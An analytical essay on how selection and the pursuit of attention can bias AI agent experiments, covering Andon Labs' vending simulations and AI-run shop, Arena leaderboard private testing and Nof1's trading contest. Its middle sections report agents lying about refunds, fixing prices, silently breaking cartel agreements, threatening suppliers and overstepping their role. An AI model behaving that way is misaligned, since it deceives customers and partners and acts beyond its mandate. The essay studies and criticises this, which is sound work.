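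A bigger audience might have made things worse for Yupp. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), users earned credits for their feedback and could spend them on the AI models or exchange them for money. Each new visitor therefore cost Yupp money, which it could recover only if somebody paid for the information visitors produced. Gupta argued at the launch that everyone who builds AI wants to know how good their models are. That is probably true, but laboratories might not pay enough for this information to support another company.

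Arena offered the public much the same thing, and its sales were growing fast when Yupp closed. Both had large audiences and Andreessen Horowitz as an investor, so neither explains the difference. Arena may have done better because laboratories already cited its ranking when they launched models, which gave them a reason to care where they ranked.

Unlike Yupp, Andon Labs had a laboratory paying it before it had an audience, so it has needed only a few more clients and some recruits from its fame. Pion will need many more customers than that to become a business, and they will have to want an agent to run their company after reading about the eggs.

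## How can the need for attention bias an experiment?

A firm can report only true numbers from an experiment and still mislead its readers. It chooses what to test, where and with whom, when to stop and what to publish, and each choice can bias the result towards a better story. This can happen even when people act in good faith, because it is natural to stop looking once they find something interesting.

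### Four points where bias can enter

A small firm might put an agent in charge of an office kitchen for a month, hoping to get a popular post out of it. The firm's choice of task already affects what it will find. With a sensible budget and a reliable supplier, the agent will probably order coffee for a month without incident. With half the budget, it has to disappoint somebody, haggle or cheat. Both are legitimate tests, but a reader who hears only that the agent cheated its supplier will think worse of the agent than one who knows the budget was too small.

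The setting and the counterparties matter just as much. An agent will have more trouble with colleagues who have heard that it is gullible and try to talk it into buying an espresso machine than with colleagues who only want coffee. In a contest between models, the opponents are also part of the setting. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines rankings built from people's votes between pairs of models. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen opponent raised one model from 19th place to 4th without any improvement in the model, although other models with similar ranks moved much less.

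The firm also decides when to stop the experiment or change the system. After ten tosses of a fair coin, heads are ahead about 38 per cent of the time. If the person tossing can stop as soon as heads take the lead within those ten tosses, that rises to about 75 per cent, even though the record of every toss is accurate. A firm does something similar if it ends the kitchen experiment the day after the agent orders 40 kg of beans, or replaces a dull model in the second week. It can also fix the faults that make its agent boring and leave the amusing ones.

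Finally, the firm chooses what to report. It can publish one email out of thousands, or one experiment out of ten, and it can describe an ordinary result in dramatic words.

Medical researchers have drawn up a similar list of ways drug companies can bias the studies they fund of their own products. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that the list includes the framing of the question, the study's design and conduct, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. All of these can bias a study without anyone inventing data.

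### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a firm runs ten experiments in which the thing it is testing has no effect. Each experiment will still show some difference by chance. Statisticians measure these differences in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Suppose also that the results follow the usual bell curve, centered on zero, but the firm publishes only the largest.

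Let Φ(x) be the chance that a single result falls below some value x. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten fall below it is:

P(largest of ten < x) = Φ(x)¹⁰

This chance is one half when Φ(x) is about 0.933, which puts x at 1.5. The largest of ten meaningless results therefore has an even chance of exceeding 1.5 standard deviations, and its average is 1.54. A reader who knew of only that one experiment would find it promising, since a single experiment would produce a result that large by chance only about 7% of the time.

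If a firm publishes only the highest result from a set of experiments, that result is expected to be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two experiments, 1.87 with twenty and 2.25 with fifty. The increase slows as experiments are added, so a firm can mislead people without discarding many.

The same thing happens when a firm ranks models. If luck typically moves an agent's profit in a simulated business by $1,000, the best of ten equally good models will appear to beat the average by about $1,540. Running each model ten times and averaging the results cuts the typical error to about $316 and the winner's false lead to about $490. Andon Labs runs each model about ten times in its simulation, which removes much of the false lead. It can't average out luck this way in its San Francisco shop, because there is only one.

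In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize, which economists call the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this idea to language model rankings and finds that the rankings tend to overestimate the winner's true performance. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this error, which comes from luck in the sample rather than from developers training on the questions.

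### What one case can prove

Most of the famous stories about agents describe single incidents rather than averages. One documented incident can support the claim that a model can do something, even if the incident was chosen because it would attract attention. Showing that a model does something often, or more often than another model, requires a count of all cases.

If an agent threatens to ruin a supplier once in a trace of 50,000 messages, and the firm posts that message, the claim that the agent made such a threat is still true, however many dull messages the staff skipped to find it. The finding may also be important, for instance if the developer believed that its training had made such threats impossible.

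The post doesn't show how often the agent makes threats. The agent made one threat in 50,000 messages (0.002 per cent), but that threat is the only message the public has seen. An agent that made 500 threats in 50,000 messages could produce an identical post, and nobody outside the firm would know that its threat rate was 500 times higher. Even the full count would leave the true rate uncertain. If the messages were independent, one threat in 50,000 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000.

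A long experiment is also very likely to produce something startling. If each message has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a threat, a run of 50,000 messages has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and ten runs of that length are almost certain to contain one between them. A firm that keeps agents running for months should therefore expect to have something to post, even if the model hardly ever misbehaves.

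The threat shows only what the model can do under particular instructions. If the agent had been told to make money at any cost, that order would be part of the finding. A single case is also much weaker evidence of a skill when luck could produce the same result. For example, an agent that doubled its money on one trade may have no talent for trading.

### When the client pays

Firms like Andon Labs face two pressures that are easy to confuse. A laboratory that pays for a test may want a flattering result, while an audience wants a surprising one. Other fields provide good evidence on both.

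The largest body of evidence on how paying clients affect research comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a drug, one would expect about 64 out of 100 industry-funded studies to do so. Industry-funded studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

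On most standard measures of quality, the industry-funded studies were no worse than the others. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks don't detect the source of the bias. It could lie in the choice of task, if a company compares its drug with a weak alternative. A more innocent explanation is that companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work.

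Medical Xpress quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, as saying that it provides "definitive evidence" of bias. But the review rates its evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, offer a cleaner comparison. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the gap disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from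 a better rating.

Comparing the ratings with Moody's rules out a general improvement in bonds as the cause, but it doesn't show that the higher ratings were wrong. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better and quicker at predicting which borrowers would default. He argues that a paying issuer shares private information with the agency, so the agency's ratings can be both higher and more accurate.

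Both effects could occur at once in AI testing. Early access to a model makes Andon Labs better informed than an outsider, but it is also something the firm could lose.

### When the audience wants a surprise

Academic researchers also compete for attention, and citations are a rough measure of how much they get. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) looked at 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments other teams had repeated. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated. Only 12 per cent of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure.

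Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. Experts who bet on the repeat experiments predicted the outcomes fairly well, so it was possible to spot the doubtful papers. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point out that their study can't show that interest caused the lower standards.

They also found no significant change in the citation gap after a failed replication, which now looks too pessimistic. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers whose findings had failed to replicate and estimated that their citations fell by 14 per cent on average. Other researchers seem to notice failed replications, but a paper that keeps 86 per cent of its citations has lost little of its influence.

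Newspapers are closer to the audience that startups need. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared newspaper coverage of research on the causes of disease with later summaries of the evidence. The newspapers never reported a first study that had found nothing. Later evidence confirmed 34 per cent of the first findings they reported, compared with 56 per cent of the follow-up findings. This preference for first findings helps startups, because a shop or café run by an agent is nearly always the first of its kind when reporters hear about it.

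The public sees results that have been selected twice. The firm chooses which incidents to post, then readers and journalists choose which posts to share. Research on viral articles has found that people are more likely to share emotional and surprising material. So even if a firm published everything, its best-known result could be its least typical.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The closest case in AI involves Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. In April 2025, when the company was still called LMArena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score.

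They gathered records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected about 5,800 votes between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models, which appear on the site under code names. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those in Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none.

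Singh and colleagues then tried the method. They submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. On the usual scale for such scores, a 17-point lead means winning about 52 per cent of the votes. Scores near the top of the ranking are so close that a little luck can move a model several places.

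The paper's estimate of how much private testing helps is less convincing, because it comes from a simulation and is inconsistent. In a summary box, testing ten versions gains about 100 points, but in the main text, testing twenty gains about 50.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* has several authors with a stake in the matter, because they work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began to investigate after noticing that visitors saw a Cohere model less often than its competitors. They disclose this in the paper, which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, later accepted.

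LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It added that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that every developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine since the start of the year.

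LMArena has a good case about the size of the gain from luck, since a model's luck won't last with new voters. Its point about the margins of error is weaker. If two identical copies of a model score differently only by luck, a developer who is allowed to hide the lower score keeps the benefit of the higher one, at least until enough new votes arrive.

New votes also don't correct for selection among versions that really differ. With 27 attempts, Meta could look for the version that Arena's visitors liked best, and that version would keep its high score as more votes came in. LMArena sees this as a service that helps developers find their best models. But the version visitors prefer may not be the best for other purposes, or even the one released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal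 to human voters. LMArena later added the publicly available version to the ranking.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena replied that its rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several versions, so a developer who read the old rules could easily have missed the opportunity.

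Later research supports the concern but suggests that the effect of 27 versions is smaller. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) note that versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so under their assumptions, 27 related versions count as only 5 to 19 independent attempts. They also examined 394 claims on a different public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, that a model was better than the one directly below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to support the claim, even assuming no private testing.

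A developer can also benefit from luck without private testing. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that, under certain conditions, a developer can improve its chance of first place by openly entering near-identical copies of a model. They compare each copy to a lottery ticket because it receives its own random set of votes. When they wrote, the top model on Arena was winning only 58 per cent of its votes against the model in 20th place.

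Arena still allows private testing but has since disclosed more about it. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, and Arena sends the results only to those developers. If a tested version becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had quietly dropped out of use when the official list had 47. They had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three, but the policy includes neither change.

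Arena now also publishes a record of changes to its methods. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 30 September 2026 it revised a score for how well agents respond to correction, because the old score gave the newest models no credit for needing fewer corrections. The reason is sensible, since a model that gets things right the first time shouldn't be at a disadvantage. But Arena changed the score after seeing which models it undervalued, and it earns its money from the companies that build such models. The record at least lets outsiders see when the score changed and ask whether the new version is better.

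### How far the comparisons hold

Clients and audiences can want opposite things from a startup. A laboratory would rather not read that its model threatened a supplier, but the public would gladly share that story. A firm that needs both would have little to post if it buried every alarming result, and it could lose a client if it exaggerated them.

However, the two pressures don't cancel out. Clients and audiences may both welcome an agent that does something astonishing, but neither has much use for one that ran a shop about as well as last year's model, made a few small mistakes and lost a little money. Ordinary results like these are therefore the most likely to go unreported, even though readers need them to judge any claim about how often a behavior occurs.

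The comparison with medicine is strongest when an AI laboratory pays for a test of its own model and can decide what becomes public. But a drug company needs successful trials before it can sell a new drug, while a laboratory can release a model that did badly at running a simulated vending machine. Anthropic therefore has less reason than a drug company to insist on a good result, and it has published unflattering results from Andon Labs. The comparison hardly applies to Nof1, which has no known laboratory clients, though its investors may have preferences.

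The pressure from a single client could be stronger than in finance, because a rating agency charges many issuers and can risk annoying one, while Andon Labs works with only a handful of laboratories. Comparison with Moody's ratings exposed the change at S&P, but outsiders have no equivalent check here because no second firm runs the same shop with the same agent. Nobody can therefore say whether a startup's results are biased, or whether any bias is close to the 27 per cent found in medicine.

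The evidence on citations and newspapers fits startups better, since they depend on attention at least as much as academics do. They also publish on their own websites, where no reviewer or editor can ask for the missing cases. When a psychology paper is wrong, another team can repeat the experiment, and the paper's citations will fall a little. A story about the San Francisco shop is harder to check, because a rival would have to lease a shop, hire staff and wait until they were late.

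## Did the search for a good story shape Andon Labs' simulations and store?

Vending-Bench is the easiest of Andon Labs' experiments to check, because the founders published its rules and results in a paper. The San Francisco shop is much harder to check, because most of what the public knows about it comes from the firm's own posts and from reporters who visited.

### How the vending simulation works

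*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. The agent can search the web, send and read email, check its storage and bank balance, and keep notes. It directs a second model to do physical tasks, such as stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

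The agent buys stock by looking up real wholesalers and emailing them. The emails never reach the companies, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the replies using facts about each company from the web. To order, the agent names the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge, and the goods arrive a few days later. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview, Petersson said that the supplier model had no instructions to be difficult.

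The simulation uses a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, the daily sales at that price and how strongly sales react to price changes. For example, if a machine sells ten cans of cola a day at $2, and each 1 per cent rise in price cuts sales by 1.5 per cent, it would sell 8.5 cans a day at $2.20. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the month and the weather, rewards a sensible variety of products and adds random noise, but it doesn't simulate complaints or refund requests.

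A run lasts 2,000 messages, or until the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, with unsold stock valued at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played for five hours.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini with $907 and the human with $844. These models are now long out of date. Sonnet's five runs also varied widely. Two failed to make money, and the worst ended with $476, so the other three must have averaged about $3,375. Backlund and Petersson admit that a single human score isn't enough to tell how often people fail.

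### The run that emailed the FBI

The FBI email comes from the shortest of Sonnet's five runs. The agent mistook an order still in transit for a delivered one, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It also misremembered the rules as ending the run after ten days without sales. It wrote to executives who didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee left its account again, it reported a cybercrime. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

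The software made this worse. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the simulation gave an agent no way to close the business and keep its money. Whenever the agent answered without using a tool, the harness also sent it the same sentence telling it to continue its mission. Petersson conceded that this repetition might be one reason models fail. He argued that the failure is still informative, because a model confused by something so silly is a long way from superintelligence. That is reasonable, but the failure is then specific to Sonnet in this harness, and Sonnet might never have written the email if it had been able to close the business.

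The paper's main comparison covers 45 runs across nine models, and the FBI run is one of them. The email may have been rare, but Backlund and Petersson found that failing runs usually started with the same mistake that led to it. The supplier's confirmation gave an arrival date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods came later in the day.

The models then failed in different ways. o3-mini typed its commands in the wrong format for about 1,300 messages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote despairing messages with about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention" over goods that had already arrived. The best-known part of the FBI story is therefore the least typical, and anyone considering using an agent would learn more from the misread delivery date.

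The paper's examples are also mostly dramatic. Of the eight tables that reproduce an agent's messages, six show breakdowns, one shows an agent that recovers, and one shows an agent running the business well. But the results table gives every model's average and worst scores, so a careful reader can see that the best runs went very well.

One of the paper's conclusions rests partly on a doubtful result. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum are identical to the cent, which suggests that its row reports one run instead of five. Backlund and Petersson conclude that full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns, partly because, across the nine models, the day an agent's memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day its sales stopped. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81.

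That wouldn't prove that memory was the cause, since a model that does little each day will take longer to reach both points. Sonnet also kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, which supports the conclusion. Still, one odd row has a large effect on a headline finding, and few people would share a post about it.

### A score in dollars

The newer version has replaced the original. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model now runs for a simulated year, and its score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs, half as many as Petersson estimated in his interview. Andon Labs also added hostile suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

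As of early August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the record with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had taken the record in February with $8,018. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business better than its rivals* gives $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same comparison.

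The founders like a dollar score because it has no ceiling. No rule caps the balance, but twelve slots and a limited number of customers restrict what a machine can earn. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year. Opus 5 earned 18 per cent of that and Opus 4.6 earned 13 per cent. It is accurate to describe the gap as five percentage points or to say that Opus 5 earned 39 per cent more, but the larger figure makes a better headline.

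Scoring models by money also widens the gaps between their scores because profits compound. An agent that reinvests early has more to sell in every later week, so a small difference in skill or luck can become a large difference in money by the end of the year. Because luck can have such a large effect, five runs are a weak basis for ranking models with similar averages.

Backlund told Latent Space that a good test has "good separation of models", with the more advanced ones ranking higher. This is a sensible check, since a test that ranked old models above new ones would probably be flawed. But a firm that applied it strictly would only publish tests that confirmed what people already believed about the models. Andon Labs isn't that strict, since in May 2026 it reported a step back in performance for Claude Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench 2 and put this in the post's title.

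A researcher who sees only the final balance can't tell whether the agent negotiated well, got lucky or cheated. *AutoVend* (2026), the paper on a newer vending test, makes this criticism of final scores in general, and notes that other tests now also measure progress along the way or attribute gains and losses to particular actions. Vending-Bench 2 instead reduced its result to one number, so the explanation has to come from the traces.

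### Lies, refunds and price-fixing

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' February report, quotes the instruction that sets the agent's goal, which is to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. Claude World describes this as the only instruction, but that can't be right, because the founders told Latent Space that the instructions are quite long.

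Opus 4.6 followed it closely. TechRadar reports that the model promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In Vending-Bench Arena, it fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

Neither incident could have happened in the original simulation, which had no refunds and no rivals. Real vendors face both, so adding them made the test more realistic. It also created two new ways to cheat for an agent told to do whatever it takes. The cheating disappears when agents are told that only ethics counts, so Andon Labs has found that some models will lie and fix prices when told to put profit first. This matters because plenty of businesses might give an agent that kind of order without thinking about it.

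Such findings can spread as anecdotes, as happened after a July 2026 round of the competitive version. The round set Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reece (2026), a blogger, quoted the best anecdote from TechCrunch's report. All three agents were paying $1.50 for a drink, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

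This makes Sol look like the worst offender because it leaves out Andon Labs' count of broken agreements. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives the totals as eleven for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. It also started a wholesale business that nobody had asked for and offered its rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

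Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Sol finished with more money than Opus 5 despite breaking far fewer agreements, which doesn't quite fit Petersson's remark, reported in etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), that more ruthless models made more money in tests. Opus 4.8 does fit it, since it behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less.

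In April, GPT-5.5 also beat Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Claude lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Comparing different models can't show whether cheating raises profits, because the models also differ in skill. The profits from Andon Labs' runs of the same model under different instructions would be much better evidence.

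Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the firm's internal business simulations. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent, so cartels were clearly not rare under those conditions. But outsiders can't examine the conditions, because the simulations are private.

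None of this looks like an effort to please Anthropic. TechFeed points out that Andon Labs published its Opus 5 findings five days after Anthropic said the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. The findings and Anthropic's claim may both be true, since Anthropic used its own standard tests.

### The shop as an experiment

Andon Market is a single shop run by a single agent, Luna, with no similar shop run by a human manager for comparison. Luna was told to make a profit, and soon after the opening it forecast one within three months, which the founders told KTVU was unlikely. But Felix, the shop's lead employee, told Axios, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). If the staff aren't trying to sell, low revenue is a poor measure of how well Luna manages a shop.

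The checkout doesn't help sales either. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who wanted to buy an Olipop soda. Felix was at the counter but wasn't allowed to sell it, so the reporter had to pick up a telephone resting on a wooden hand and ask Luna, which replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A phone call with an AI gives visitors something to talk about, but it is slower than paying a clerk. If Andon Labs insisted on the phone, it reduced the revenue it was trying to measure, but if Luna chose it, that choice is evidence about Luna's judgement.

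People do much of the managing. According to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's April report, Andon Labs' team handles personnel matters, and Luna changed an early staffing decision after talking to the team. etailment reports that the company has stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for this themselves.

Felix told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that it is "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI keeps a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still considers Luna a "decent manager", mainly because it is flexible about time off.

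The shop's finances are even harder to attribute to Luna. Etailment reports that the shop took in only about $20,000 in the five months to mid-September. That is about $4,000 a month, between half and two-thirds of the monthly revenue Luna had stated in the spring. High prices are one likely reason, since Luna was asking $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The AI model also cost about $20,000, so the gap between revenue and model costs was smaller than SFGate suggested.

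Luna's fund had shrunk by about $40,000. If the shop's revenue goes back into it, Luna has spent about $60,000. Five months' rent and the cost of the model would take up $57,500 of this. The remaining $2,500 could not cover stock, furniture and the wages of two full-time employees, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the shop's costs separately. The screens in the shop show its sales to the dollar, but neither the sales nor the fund's balance shows the shop's real profit or loss.

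Andon Labs had also switched Luna to Claude Fable 5 by July, so the five-month result can't be attributed to any one model. The shop lost money both before and after the switch. According to the Ukrainian summary, it lost about $13,000 in April, though much of that may have been opening costs.

The August dismissal, the shop's most famous result, depended on people before and after Luna's recommendation. According to News Anyway, Luna retrieved its attendance policy only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for existing policies and to consider whether a worker who had been late was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

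Luna, an AI manager, failed to act for months and recommended dismissing a worker only after its owner, Andon Labs, asked whether he was still a good fit. Headlines reported this as an AI firing a human. The question itself suggested that he might not be a good fit. Without it, the worker might have kept his job, and Andon Labs would have had a duller story about a lenient manager. The firm did disclose that it had prompted Luna, and it put the delay first in the title of its post, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

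SFGate's reporter concluded that the experiment wasn't set up to give proper results. That is right for testing whether an AI can run a shop at a profit. The shop has been more useful for finding out what can go wrong, because one shop is enough to establish that Luna forgot its own rules.

### Judging the four points of bias

The strongest evidence that Andon Labs considers its audience is its choice of tasks. The founders pick projects by what is fun, and have said they will choose future ones by "whatever tells the story" best. They started with a long list of possible businesses, including online shops. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that even a badly run vending machine gets customers if people walk past it, whereas nobody may find a new website. Petersson added that everyone understands a vending machine, and that informing the public about AI was one of the firm's "side quests".

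This supports the suspicion that a good story influences what the firm builds, but it doesn't make the task a bad one. An AI that can gather money over long periods would be more dangerous, so safety researchers have good reason to measure that ability. *AutoVend* lists five other research groups that published tests with simulated shops in 2026, and presumably at least some had reasons other than publicity.

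Blueprint-Bench is evidence against the suspicion that the search for a good story shaped Andon Labs' work. Agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments, a task that involves no deception or money. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* explains that a score of 0 means no better than random and 1 means a perfect plan. The test has attracted little notice, but Andon Labs built a second version and still reports results from it for new models, which a firm that cared only about attention would not have done.

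By Petersson's own account, the order to do whatever it takes makes cheating more likely. The refunds and rivals give the agents opportunities to cheat. Public evidence can't show whether Andon Labs chose these conditions because they make better stories. A safety researcher would also choose them to find out how a model behaves under pressure. The original simulation had helpful suppliers, which counts against the idea that the firm always sets out to provoke its agents, though the agents broke down anyway.

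Most of the evidence suggests that Andon Labs doesn't stop or change its simulations at convenient moments. Every run has a fixed length, and every model gets the same harness. Backlund told Latent Space that one shouldn't change a test after making it, partly because running all the models again is expensive. Backlund and Petersson also tested some of their settings on a small model, GPT-4o mini. With a $5 fee, every run ended within 100 days. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the agent tended to just wait for the next day.

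The shop has no such protection. Andon Labs can switch the model, prompt Luna or end the experiment whenever it likes. The switch to Fable 5 may have been an ordinary upgrade, and the prompt about the late worker may have come from concern for the business. Public evidence is not enough to determine whether the prospect of a story affected the timing.

Andon Labs has published results in which models behaved well, although its founders have called improving behaviour less interesting. That remark is worrying because they decide what to publish about a model's behaviour. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that the model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and that the firm found none of the deception seen in them. The firm also published GPT-5.5's clean win in April.

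If such results get little attention, readers may be more to blame than the firm. A link to the Opus 4.8 post had one point and no comments on Hacker News when a mirror site copied it, though another submission may have done better. GPT-5.5's win did find an audience, helped by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who shared it. Laboratories are happy to publicise good behaviour by their own models, especially when a competitor's model behaved badly in the same test.

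Butter-Bench, the household robot test, is the clearest example of a story outlasting the behaviour it describes. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, summarises the main result as a large gap between humans and language models, which still struggle to coordinate a task and to understand physical space. But people remember the robot's "existential crisis", in which the model controlling it began writing musicals. The founders admit that later models didn't do this to the same extent.

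Andon Labs deserves credit for the admission, and Backlund has complained that attention to failures obscures what agents can do. But the firm benefits from the old stories whether or not newer models still behave that way. The public evidence therefore contradicts the idea that Andon Labs hides good behaviour, but supports the milder charge that it illustrates its results with the strangest moments. Outsiders can't tell how much it leaves out altogether, since only the firm knows how many private simulations it has run and what happened in them.

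## What can Nof1's live trading contest show?

Alpha Arena is much easier for readers to check than Andon Labs' private simulations, because anyone could watch the models trade during the first season and read the reasons they gave. But the season is best known for its ranking of six models, and 17 days of trading are too few to show which one trades best.

### How the first season worked

The season ran from the evening of 17 October 2025, New York time, to 5 p.m. on 3 November. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each and told them to make as much money as they could. Two were Chinese, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek v3.1, and four were American, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. The models could bet on the prices of six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin, and received no news.

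Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model recent prices, standard indicators calculated from them and the state of its account. The model could then open, hold or close a position. To open one, it had to choose the size, give its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and set the prices at which to take its profit or cut its loss. It had no record of its earlier decisions apart from the plans attached to its open positions.

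The models traded perpetual contracts, which are bets with no expiry date on the price of a coin. A trader can go long, which pays if the price rises, or short, which pays if it falls. Leverage means taking a position larger than the deposit behind it. With leverage of 20, the maximum according to Sina, a $1,000 deposit supports a $20,000 position, and a 5 per cent move against it wipes out the deposit.

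Nof1 published one of Claude's trades in detail. On 19 October, with $10,259 in its account, Claude went long on 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 each, a position of roughly $67,000. Bitcoin rose by less than 3 per cent to Claude's target of $111,000, and the trade closed in under 16 hours with a profit of about $1,840 before fees, or 18 per cent of the account. If the price had fallen to Claude's stop-loss level instead, the trade would have lost about $1,030.

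All six models had the same data and instructions, but Nof1 set five of them to reason for as long as their settings allowed before answering, and ran the sixth, Qwen3-Max, without this. Qwen won, though one account isn't enough evidence to conclude that reasoning hurts trading.

### How far the results moved

The table compares each model's return shortly before the contest ended with two versions of the final result. The first column comes from Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*. ForkLog took its final figures from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

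| Model | 31 October (Datawallet) | Final (ForkLog) | Final (Sina) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +31% | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +48% | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −12% | −42% | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −39% | −58% | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −67% | −46% | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −75% | −59% | −63% |

The two final versions differ only on the losers' results. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also puts GPT-5's loss at 63 per cent. Perhaps some of the losing accounts still had open positions when one set of figures came out.

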